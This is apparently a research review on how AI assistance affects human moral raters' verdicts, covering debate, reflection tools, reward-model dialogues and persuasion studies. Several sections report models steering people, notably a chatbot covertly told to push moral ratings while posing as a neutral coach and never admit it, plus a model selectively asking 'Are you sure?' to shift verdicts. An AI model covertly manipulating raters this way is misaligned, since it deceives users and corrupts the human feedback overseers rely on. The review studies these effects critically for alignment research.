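Even when both debaters get 300 words, several decisions are left to whoever sets up the debate, which will often be the supplying model. The wording of the question, for example, can favour one side. If the model asks whether the kidney should go to the patient who would live longest with it, B's debater has to spend much of its space explaining why years of life aren't all that matters. If the model asks whether a hospital may let a patient die so that another can stop dialysis, A's debater has to justify that death instead.

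The model also determines how strong each side's case is. A's debater could argue that young lives are worth more, which many raters would find offensive. Or it could argue that A has had 23 fewer years of life than B and has a claim to some of what B has enjoyed. Both arguments favour the younger patient and are about the same length, but a rater who reads only the first may reject A's case without seeing its strongest version. Arguments of equal length can also differ in how many factual claims they make, which Hackenburg and colleagues linked to persuasion.

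Asking people who hold a view is probably the best way to check whether a debater has made the strongest case for it. If people who would give A the kidney say that A's debater left out their main reason, the debate is unbalanced, even if both sides have the same word count. To find missing positions, the developer can ask a separate group of raters to say in their own words what should happen and why, before any model has framed the question. Answers that come up repeatedly should get their own debater. Raters should also be able to reject every position in the debate and say which consideration is missing.

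These checks make debates slower and more expensive. A good position that occurs to almost nobody will still be absent. Adding debaters also gives the rater more to read and may confuse them. Three or four positions are probably manageable for a kidney case, but choosing which to include is itself a moral judgment.

### From factual questions to moral ones

Debate should correct factual premises fairly well in moral cases too. If a rater's verdict depends on a false belief about dialysis, a debate should still be able to correct that belief when the final question is a moral one. Debate may also still protect raters against one-sided persuasion, because that protection seems to come from having an opponent who replies, and an opponent can reply to a moral argument too. We have less reason to expect that when raters change their answers, the changes will tend to be improvements. In Rahman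 and colleagues' debates, people changed their answers in about 26% of sessions. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell that people corrected a mistake in about 17% of all sessions and made a new one in about 10%. A developer running the same debates on moral questions would have no answer key, and could see how often raters changed their answers but not how often the changes were improvements.

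None of these studies tested debate on human moral raters. Debate might change many of their verdicts, or hardly any if the two sides' arguments cancel out. Nobody knows whether the changes would last a week, or whether human raters would favour the side they read last as strongly as Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second debater.

An experimenter can test whether debate protects raters from one-sided persuasion without knowing which verdicts are correct. One group of raters would read a debate, a second would hear from a consultant arguing for A, a third would hear from a consultant arguing for B, and a control group would judge twice without help. The experimenter would then repeat the three assisted conditions with a different model supplying the arguments. Comparing the two consultancy groups would show how much verdicts depend on which side the consultant argues. If debate protects raters,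 changing the model should affect verdicts after debate much less than changing the consultant's side affects verdicts after consultancy. If the two effects are about the same size, hearing both sides has not protected raters from the influence of the model that wrote the arguments.

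## Giving raters time to reflect

Facts, recommendations and debates all give raters more to read. A developer can also leave the case as it is and ask raters to think about it for longer. People use the word "reflection" for at least four procedures. Each could change a verdict for a different reason, even though reflection seems like the most neutral kind of help because nobody argues for either patient.

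A longer deadline lets raters finish reading and compare the patients properly, which should reduce hasty mistakes, but raters who have already made up their minds may spend the extra minutes waiting. An instruction such as "consider your reasons before you answer" affects how raters use the time, but it may also lead them to think the experimenter expects a different answer. A delay of a day or more before the second verdict lets tiredness or a bad mood wear off, but it also leaves time for the wavering that seems to cause most reversals among raters who get no help. In guided questioning, a person or a model asks the rater about the case, for example whether it matters that Patient A has children. This can bring up a consideration the rater had overlooked, so it is more like giving the rater an argument than giving them time to reflect.

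### Whether longer thought favours one answer

Many experiments on reflection and moral judgment test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He proposes that the thought of pushing a man off a bridge to save five others provokes a quick emotional reaction against it, which slower reasoning about harms and benefits can override. Psychologists call it a utilitarian judgment when someone approves of sacrificing one person to save five, and a deontological judgment when someone rejects the sacrifice, as a rule against killing would require. If Greene is right, reflection should make people's judgments more utilitarian.

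Some early evidence supported him. For *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene had some participants take the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas. The test's short puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer, so people do better if they doubt their first thought. Taking the test first led to more utilitarian verdicts, especially among people who reflected more on the puzzles. However, the test may make people more sceptical, which isn't the same as giving them longer to think about the dilemma.

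In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged four dilemmas, including the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. In one experiment, some participants had to answer quickly and others had to wait first. In another, some participants judged the dilemmas while doing a second task that took up part of their mental capacity. Neither time pressure nor the extra task had a detectable effect on their verdicts.

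*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Experimenters varied how much participants reflected by using time limits, distracting or exhausting tasks, and prompts to think carefully or go with a gut reaction. On average, reflection made verdicts more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). Small studies that contradicted Greene's theory seem to be missing from the journals. When Rehren corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.02 with one method and to −0.11 with another method that is known to overcorrect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, also concludes that selective citation has made the evidence look more consistent than it is.

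The effects in Rehren's analysis averaged near zero but varied more than chance would explain, so reflection may make verdicts more utilitarian in some settings and less so in others.

### Fast answers and slow answers

Most of these experiments compared different people, but in the fast-then-slow method, each participant answers the same dilemma twice, first with little opportunity to reason and then with plenty. Bago and De Neys (2019) used this method in a study included in Rehren's analysis. Participants first answered under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again with instructions to take their time and consider the dilemma carefully. Most people whose slow answer was utilitarian had already given that answer when rushed, so slow reasoning doesn't seem necessary for a utilitarian verdict. Bialek and Terbeck (2016), in *Can cognitive psychological research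 on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, also report that people who give deontological answers still respond to consequences, even when a memory task occupies them.

Students in Japan gave fewer utilitarian verdicts on a trolley problem after they had more time to think. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 119 female students five seconds to say whether someone should pull the lever that diverts the trolley. The students then filled in a ten-item questionnaire and judged the case again with no time limit. They judged it a third time after discussing it for about five minutes in groups of three or four. The share who favoured pulling the lever fell from 52.9% in the first judgment to 43.7% in the second and 37.0% in the third.

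The questionnaire answers may explain this. By the end, students agreed more strongly with statements about not wanting to be responsible for a death, and those who agreed most were less likely to favour pulling the lever. Agreement with statements about rights and dignity did not consistently predict their verdicts. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore suggest that the students became more reluctant to take responsibility, rather than more committed to a rule against killing. They link this to Japan's interdependent culture, in which losing the good opinion of others can be especially harmful.

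But the experiment had no participants from another culture for comparison, and no control group that answered three times under the same conditions. The questionnaire between the first two verdicts could also have influenced the students. Seven of its ten statements gave reasons against pulling the lever, such as "I am likely to regret victimizing one person", and only three gave reasons for pulling it. So the questionnaire, rather than the extra time, may have caused some of the fall from 52.9% to 43.7%.

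### What people think about

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, studied what people think about rather than how long they think. In three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants, everyone judged 48 dilemmas. Some participants had to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and others had to rely on their gut reactions. Acting would do more good than harm in some dilemmas and more harm than good in others, and the relevant moral norm either forbade or required the action.

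These variations let the researchers separate three influences that a trolley verdict mixes together. In their model, a participant answers according to the consequences with probability $C$. If not, the participant follows the norm with probability $N$. If neither decides the matter, the participant favours doing nothing with probability $I$. In a trolley-type case, the consequences favour acting and the norm forbids it, so the probability of approving the action is

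$$P(\text{approve}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

The fitted values from the second experiment show how reflection can affect people's judgments without affecting the usual measure.

| | Gut reaction | Thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to consequences, $C$ | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Sensitivity to norms, $N$ | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Preference for doing nothing, $I$ | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Approval in a trolley-type case, from the formula | 44% | 43% |

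People who thought about reasons paid more attention to both consequences and norms. In a trolley-type case, these changes affect approval in opposite directions, so it hardly changes. An experimenter who used only such cases would have concluded that thinking about reasons had no effect.

Of the three changes, only the increase in sensitivity to norms appeared in all three experiments. Extra time doesn't seem to explain it, since the groups took about equally long, at least after the researchers removed unusually slow participants. In the third experiment, another group had to pause and think about their gut reactions. They were no more sensitive to norms than people who simply relied on their gut reactions, so the increase seems to come specifically from looking for reasons.

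However, only the people told to think about reasons expected to explain their answers at the end, so they may have chosen answers that would be easy to defend to the researchers. A rater who expects a developer to read their explanation could do the same.

These results suggest that reflection doesn't lead everyone toward one answer. A rater may think about the lives saved, a rule against killing or their own responsibility, and each can lead to a different verdict. The instructions and the expected audience can influence which of these comes to mind. A developer therefore can't assume that a verdict is closer to the truth because it took longer, or judge a period of reflection by whether it made verdicts more utilitarian.

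The experiments may also underestimate how much a longer deadline can help raters. A trolley dilemma takes seconds to understand, and its outcomes are certain. A kidney case may require a rater to compare two patients on a dozen facts, and a rater under time pressure could easily miss one. More time should help most in cases like that, but trolley experiments can't measure how much.

### Defending a verdict or revising it

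The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and then reason mainly to justify them. He points to people who remain convinced that something is wrong even when they can't say why. If he is right, raters given extra time may defend their first verdict better but not change it. Tinghög and colleagues found no effect in their experiments, which fits this view but also fits the view that quick and slow reasoning reach the same answer independently.

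Research on logical reasoning suggests how this could happen. Bialek and Terbeck explain that people tend to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and look for flaws mainly when they don't. Similarly, a rater who favours A may accept the case for A without checking it, but examine the case for B closely.

Ng and colleagues describe experiments by Stanley and colleagues in which participants first judged a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. Participants rarely changed their decisions, even after considering reasons against them. Ng and colleagues instead asked people to think about reasons before answering, and found an effect. This difference is another reason to add groups that skip the first verdict, as a Solomon four-group design does.

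But people do sometimes revise their judgments for good reasons. In a second experiment, Paxton and colleagues asked participants about consensual incest between adult siblings, which people tend to condemn emotionally even when they hear arguments in its defence. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when participants had extra time to deliberate. If they had just been defending their first reaction, the quality of the argument shouldn't have mattered. So a few minutes to reflect may help raters more after they have read a good argument than when they have nothing new to consider.

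Haidt also allows that other people can change someone's mind by leading them to a new intuition. Raters usually work alone, so they would have to imagine those other people. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "deliberation within", and argues that much of democratic deliberation happens in people's heads, as they imagine how a decision looks to others, including those who aren't present. A rater who has chosen A could spend two minutes imagining how someone who chose B would respond.

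Such private reflection would address a weakness of ordinary surveys. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe poll results as "raw" opinions that respondents have not had to examine or justify. They contrast these results with deliberative polls, in which participants learn about an issue and discuss it before answering again. But they point out that deliberative polls usually restrict participants to options the organizers chose in advance. A forced choice between A and B similarly restricts a rater who favours a lottery.

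### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

Two recent systems use an AI model to guide people's reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that produces a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a software agent picking apples in a shared orchard behaved respectfully toward the other agents.

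The system groups similar recorded behaviours and shows the participant a typical example from each group. The participant says whether each example is respectful and why. GPT-3.5 then guesses which features the participant is using, suggests others to consider, and asks why these do or don't matter. Participants who changed their definition of respect could go through the examples again, and 7 of the 21 did.

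The system next asks about the behaviour it finds hardest to classify. If it assigns probability $p_1$ to "respectful" and $p_0$ to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|,$$

which is greatest when the two probabilities are equal. The system then uses a language model as the reward model. It receives the whole conversation and judges whether new behaviours are respectful by that person's standards.

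After the dialogue, which took about 16 minutes on average, participants labelled 50 behaviours. The reward model scored 68% on behaviours it had not seen, against 59% for a version that used the participant's examples and explanations without the reflective exchange. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without it, but with so few people, the interval for the 12-point improvement runs from 4 to 27 points.

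In the car study, however, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels reached 79%. Based on the average times Blair and colleagues report, 30 labels would take about 7 minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18. A developer who only wants to predict such verdicts may do better to collect more labels. Reflection looked more useful in the orchard study, where a network trained on 30 labels reached only 59%.

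It is also unclear whether reflection improved anyone's judgment. Participants didn't give comparable labels before the dialogue, so Blair and colleagues couldn't measure how much the verdicts changed. They tested both reward models on labels given after the dialogue. Suppose GPT-3.5 suggests that a respectful agent should collect garbage before picking apples, and the participant agrees. The participant's later labels will reflect that suggestion, and a reward model given the conversation will predict them more accurately. The improvement in accuracy could therefore mean that the dialogue helped people express what they already valued, or that it taught them a definition that the reward model could use to predict their labels.

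The interviews suggest that some participants refined their own ideas and others adopted new ones. Blair and colleagues write that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect, and they count this as a benefit of reflection.

### Mapping the choices behind an answer

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) give people a map of the choices that lead to different answers. Five computer science graduate students each chose a controversial request from the CoVal data, the public judgments of model answers that Hitzig and colleagues analysed. They spent about ten minutes ranking four ready-made answers, and described the ideal answer and the factors an assistant should consider.

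Each student then spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of decisions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had prepared for their request. In one request, a landlord asks how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The first decision in the tree is about what the landlord wants, which could be the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction, or just a chance to complain. The next decisions are about what problems could result from helping and how the assistant should respond. Each series of choices leads to a different answer, and the average tree in this part of the study had 173 decisions and 394 answers. The students marked paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and could then revise their descriptions.

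Two students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted an assistant to begin with the harms when someone asks why skin-whitening products are popular in parts of Asia. Afterwards, the student preferred an answer that explained the background and let the user choose what to explore. Two others still wanted the assistant to refuse, but one added a reason and the other an offer of help. The fifth kept the same ideal answer and added three factors. One student said that seeing so many options "forced me to put myself in the shoes of more people", which is close to what Goodin means by "deliberation within".

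Ye and colleagues report these revisions and the students' comments, but they don't measure whether the new descriptions were better. Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom said that greater clarity had made them less confident. A drop in confidence seems reasonable if the student had discovered a serious alternative, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a failure. The study also had no group that spent another 35 minutes thinking without the tree, and five students are too few to estimate how often a tree changes people's views.

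### Who chooses the questions

In both systems, a model decides much of what people reflect on, so it can influence a verdict without stating a fact or recommending an answer. If a rater has chosen A, a model could ask whether they would still choose A if A had no children, or if B were just as young. It could instead ask whether they had considered how many years A stands to lose. All three questions are fair, but the first two encourage the rater to doubt the verdict, while the third encourages them to defend it.

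Even a question with no moral content can steer raters if the model asks it selectively. Suppose 50 of 100 raters choose A and the rest choose B, and one in five would answer differently if asked again. A model that asks "Are you sure?" only of those who chose A would move about ten of them to B without giving any reason. The model should ask every rater to reconsider the same number of times.

A map of choices can steer people by leaving options out. Ye and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check its own trees for missing options, but a model that omits an option when building a tree may also fail to flag it when checking. They consulted one alignment researcher about how the trees should work, and organized the trees around the tension between giving users what they ask for and preventing harm. Someone who thinks the main issue is honesty or fairness would have to fit their view into that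 structure. A participant in another part of the study, who used a tree to write a philosophy essay, worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", although they found the tree helpful overall.

Fixed questions, like a fixed list of facts, are easier to inspect, and the model can't tailor them to a rater's first answer. A developer could ask every rater what the strongest reason against their verdict is, which fact would change it, and what the patient who loses out might say. But fixed questions aren't neutral either, as the Japanese questionnaire shows.

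Raters who choose their own questions may only look for support for what they already believe, as some of the philosophy participants found with ChatGPT. One said that their beliefs had too much influence on the examples they gave ChatGPT, and that the tree's ready-made thought experiments avoided this problem. A model's questions can therefore bring up things the rater wouldn't have thought of, which makes them both useful and risky.

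With silence, the rater sees the same case for the same number of minutes, gets no new considerations, and then answers again. Judging by the trolley experiments, this probably won't change many verdicts on average, although it could help a rater who had misread the case. Silence is mainly useful as a comparison. An experimenter could randomly assign raters to silence, fixed questions, their own questions or a model's questions, and give every group equal time. If the questions shift verdicts no more than silence does, and raters catch no more of their own mistakes, the developer can leave the questions out and avoid the risk of steering raters.

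## How the supplying model's own values move raters

A supplying model can ask every rater the same fixed questions and still favour one answer, if its moral outlook affects how it discusses the case. Measuring this effect requires two models that differ in little besides their values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came close to this by giving the same model two sets of instructions.

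### One model with two outlooks

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with it, for two or three exchanges on average, and then judged the dilemma again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

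Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation. Like the model that Ng and colleagues fitted, it separates influences that are mixed together in a trolley verdict, in this case by adding dilemmas in which rules and consequences agree. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both count against the act.

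The method assumes that a person answers by consequences with probability $U$. If not, the person follows the rule against harm with probability $D$, and otherwise accepts the harm. The chances of rejecting the harmful act are then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{agreement}) = U + (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-U)D.$$

$U$ is the rate at which a person rejects the harm in agreement cases minus the rate in conflict cases. $D$ is the conflict-case rate divided by $1-U$. Suppose one person rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreement cases and six of the ten conflict cases, while another rejects it in six and three. Both have a $U$ of 0.3, so they are equally sensitive to consequences, but $D$ is 0.86 for the first person and 0.43 for the second.

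The table gives the average scores, which Lyu and colleagues put on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| | A week before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-following, consequence-based chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Concern for consequences, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Concern for consequences, consequence-based chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

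Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-following and 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in rule-following had shrunk by about two fifths, so Lyu and colleagues' description of the decay as slight is fair only for concern about consequences.

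They also conclude that participants internalized the arguments. That is possible, but the third session used the same 20 dilemmas, and some participants may have remembered their answers from after they talked to the chatbot. New dilemmas would have better tested whether their moral outlook had changed.

The experiment has an unusual strength as a test of swapping one model for another, because the chatbots' instructions were the only planned difference between them. But those instructions committed each chatbot to a single moral theory, which no sensible developer would do with a model that helps raters. The results therefore show the effect a strong, consistent leaning can have, and two ordinary models could easily differ much less.

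### From dilemmas to policies

In the second study, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas either alone or with one of the chatbots. There was no earlier session, so the group that judged alone serves as the baseline. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot lowered concern for consequences by 0.60 and the consequence-based chatbot raised it by 0.61. The shared shift is therefore about zero, and almost all of the movement depended on which chatbot a person used. Rule-following rose by 0.63 with the rule-based chatbot and did not change significantly with the consequence-based one.

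Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 policies, from legal euthanasia to compulsory military service, and rated each one. Neither chatbot had discussed any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot strengthened rule-following, which made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and less likely to agree with 10 of them. These effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

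These figures come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on rule-following by the association between rule-following and opposition to a policy. Random assignment supports a causal reading of the chatbot's effect but not of the association, because people with high rule-following scores may oppose new policies for some other reason. So the analysis is weaker evidence than a direct difference in policy support between the groups would be.

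The effect appeared on policies with little in common politically, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. A simpler explanation is that some participants may just have become readier to say no. Every dilemma asks whether a harmful act is appropriate, so process dissociation can't distinguish respect for rules from a general preference for doing nothing, although the model that Ng and colleagues used can.

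A developer should worry about effects that carry over to later cases. If 20 conversations about dilemmas can change how someone judges a vaccination policy, help with the first kidney case may influence a rater's verdict on the fiftieth, even if the rater judges that one without help.

### A chatbot that always pushed toward the middle

Lyu's chatbots argued openly from a moral theory, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that concealed its aim. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight fairly minor wrongs on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same wrong again.

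In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the wrongdoing. Its instructions called it an "ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but also told it to push the rating in a set direction and never admit this. In the other four rounds, a control version chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. These figures cover the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, only 26 of whom had any rounds where the chatbot argued for strictness. Average ratings in the control rounds hardly changed.

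Participants rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the control one, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the influence. The inference is shaky, because the control chatbot talked about cats and it is hard to know what "convincing" means for such a chatbot. Participants might also have noticed that the persuading chatbot was meant to change their minds without finding it especially convincing. Asking them directly about its purpose would have settled whether they noticed.

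A more serious problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Regression to the mean alone would move extreme ratings that way. A thoughtful conversation with no hidden aim might also moderate an extreme rating by bringing up considerations on the other side. The control conversations can't rule out that second explanation, because they weren't about the wrong.

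To answer the first objection, Teng and colleagues split the control rounds into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed moved toward the middle. The difference between pushed and control ratings was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). Regression to the mean therefore doesn't seem to explain the immediate change.

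Their reply works less well for the two-week result. Between the second rating and the follow-up, control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control ratings narrowed the gap between the two groups, so the chatbot's effect relative to the control was shrinking. Teng and colleagues do not report the relevant comparison, which is between the two groups' total change from the first rating to the follow-up.

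They do report that, after two weeks, a persuasion index was still higher in the rounds about morality than in the control rounds (p = 0.043). But in the morality rounds, the index counts any movement toward the middle as positive. In the control rounds, it counts only upward movement as positive, so high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise partly cancel out. Regression to the mean could therefore produce a difference between the two.

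There is also no good evidence for the abstract's claim that the effect grew. Neither set of ratings changed significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. The published effect sizes are larger at the follow-up (1.0 to more than 2) than at the end of the conversation (0.7 to 1.6), but they appear to be the standard deviations of the changes, entered by mistake. Treating them as standard deviations reproduces the reported p-values. If that is what they are, the true effect sizes are about 0.5 to 0.8 at both times.

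An experimenter could fix most of these problems by choosing the direction of the push at random, as Lyu and colleagues in effect did, and by adding a group that discusses the wrongdoing with a chatbot that isn't instructed to push them either way. The study is decent evidence that a covert push works for a few minutes on a small sample of young adults, but poor evidence about how long the effect lasts.

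### Telling people what they value

A model can also influence raters by describing them. If a model tells a rater that they care most about life expectancy, the rater might then choose accordingly, either to be consistent or because the description seems perceptive. This could happen in a reflective dialogue with a system such as Blair and colleagues', where the model guesses which features a person is using.

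Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested the idea at Duke University using decisions about kidney allocation. The researchers told participants that an AI had assessed their values, but had actually assigned the assessments at random. Participants then chose between pairs of 40-year-old patients, where one would live longer with the transplant and the other had more dependent children.

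In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read the assessment and made the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In the second, 322 people read the assessment before making any choices. People told by the supposed AI that they cared more about life expectancy gave the kidney to the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% in a group that received no assessment. The difference narrowly missed significance, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.056). Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect.

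In the third study, with 369 people, the AI's life-expectancy assessment raised the figure only from 40% to 45% (p = 0.15). The same assessment from "expert psychologists" raised it to 60%, a clearly significant increase.

In the paper by Chan and colleagues, invented feedback changed people's choices when they believed it came from psychologists, and it may have done so when they believed it came from an AI. Their poster goes further than this evidence supports, claiming that AI feedback, even when fake, can influence moral judgments about kidneys. Most of the experiments on recommendations found no consistent advantage for human advisers, so people may trust psychologists more to tell them what they are like than to tell them what is right.

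The contrast between the first two studies hints that people who have already made some choices are harder to influence in this way. If so, collecting the unaided verdicts first would give raters some protection. But the second study also used more varied patients and more explicit wording, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

The AI described some people as caring more about dependents. Of those the researchers asked straight away, about a third disagreed, and they chose the longer-lived patient 81% of the time. They could have been reacting against the feedback, but more likely they already cared about life expectancy and disagreed because the description was wrong.

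### Leanings that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which way to push raters. A developer who wants honest verdicts would instead tell the supplying model to be neutral. Teng's chatbot doesn't show what happens then, because its apparent neutrality hid its other instructions. The question for partial idealization is whether a model that really has been told to be neutral still moves raters toward its own views.

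In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending, with help from either a neutral chatbot or one of two chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The researchers controlled the content and used neither misinformation nor open partisanship. People who used the value-framed chatbots still made significantly different budget choices from those who used the neutral one. The researchers chose this framing deliberately, but a model could frame an issue in much the same way without anyone intending it.

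A study from Yale provides more direct evidence. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) reports that the sort of summary popular chatbots write when asked a simple question about a historical event influenced readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this happened even when the information was accurate and the question neutral. A summary of two patients' prospects is a similar kind of text, and a model can slant it by choosing which true facts to include.

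People can also pick up a bias from an algorithm that offers no arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Participants' own judgments became more biased as a result. The procedure is close to what a moral rater would go through if shown a model's verdict after each case, though judging faces isn't moral judgment.

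None of this work measures how much a neutrally instructed model changes people's moral verdicts. The closest precedent is the trolley advice that Krügel and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, because nobody had told it which side to take.

A developer could measure this effect by asking each of several models for its own verdict on each case, many times and in fresh conversations, before any rater sees the case. The models would then help randomly assigned raters under identical neutral instructions. Suppose model A would give the kidney to the younger patient in 80% of its answers and model B in 30%. If A's raters also move further toward the younger patient than B's, and the same pattern holds across many cases, the models' leanings are probably influencing the raters. If the shifts are unrelated to the models' own verdicts, the neutral instructions may be preventing that influence.

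### AI against expert persuaders

A leaning matters more if the model is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, compares AI models with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The models moved opinions about 13 points further than an unrelated chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 7.2 for the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

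The strongest human group consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000, but moved opinions by only 8.3 points. Most returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, and then moved opinions by 9.7 points.

The models no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited the models' messages to about the length and speed of a debater's. A model normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater wrote 54 in a minute and a half. The limits reduced the models' checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. A developer could limit a supplying model in the same way, but raters would then get fewer useful facts too.

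In a final experiment, models and canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the models raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by about 7p, so the models' advantage extends beyond survey answers to donations.

The 13 points are a poor guide to how far a neutral model would move a moral verdict, because moral rating differs from these tasks in several ways. Each persuader had a position to defend, which a supplying model shouldn't have. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, much longer than most raters would spend on a case. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human, while raters would normally know that a model was helping them. And a large number of facts may shift opinions on policy more readily than they shift a choice between two patients.

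Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A developer therefore can't count on raters to report a model that gets its facts wrong.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for the participants, but if a developer records a rater's verdict a minute after the help, the label will reflect the full effect even if the rater later returns to their old view.

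### Whether a warning helps

The simplest safeguard would be to tell raters that the model may be biased. The most discouraging evidence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both their posts and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

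*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested autocomplete suggestions on 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text, and that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views.

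The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither message significantly reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the paper as saying that the messages were inspired by those in real AI applications, so a developer who copies a standard disclaimer shouldn't expect it to reduce the shift much.

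Other warnings have worked. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of most economists' view while staying truthful. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. These warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive.

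In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants in a medical setting followed fewer of an AI's incorrect suggestions, and picked up less of its bias, when the researchers emphasized how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right.

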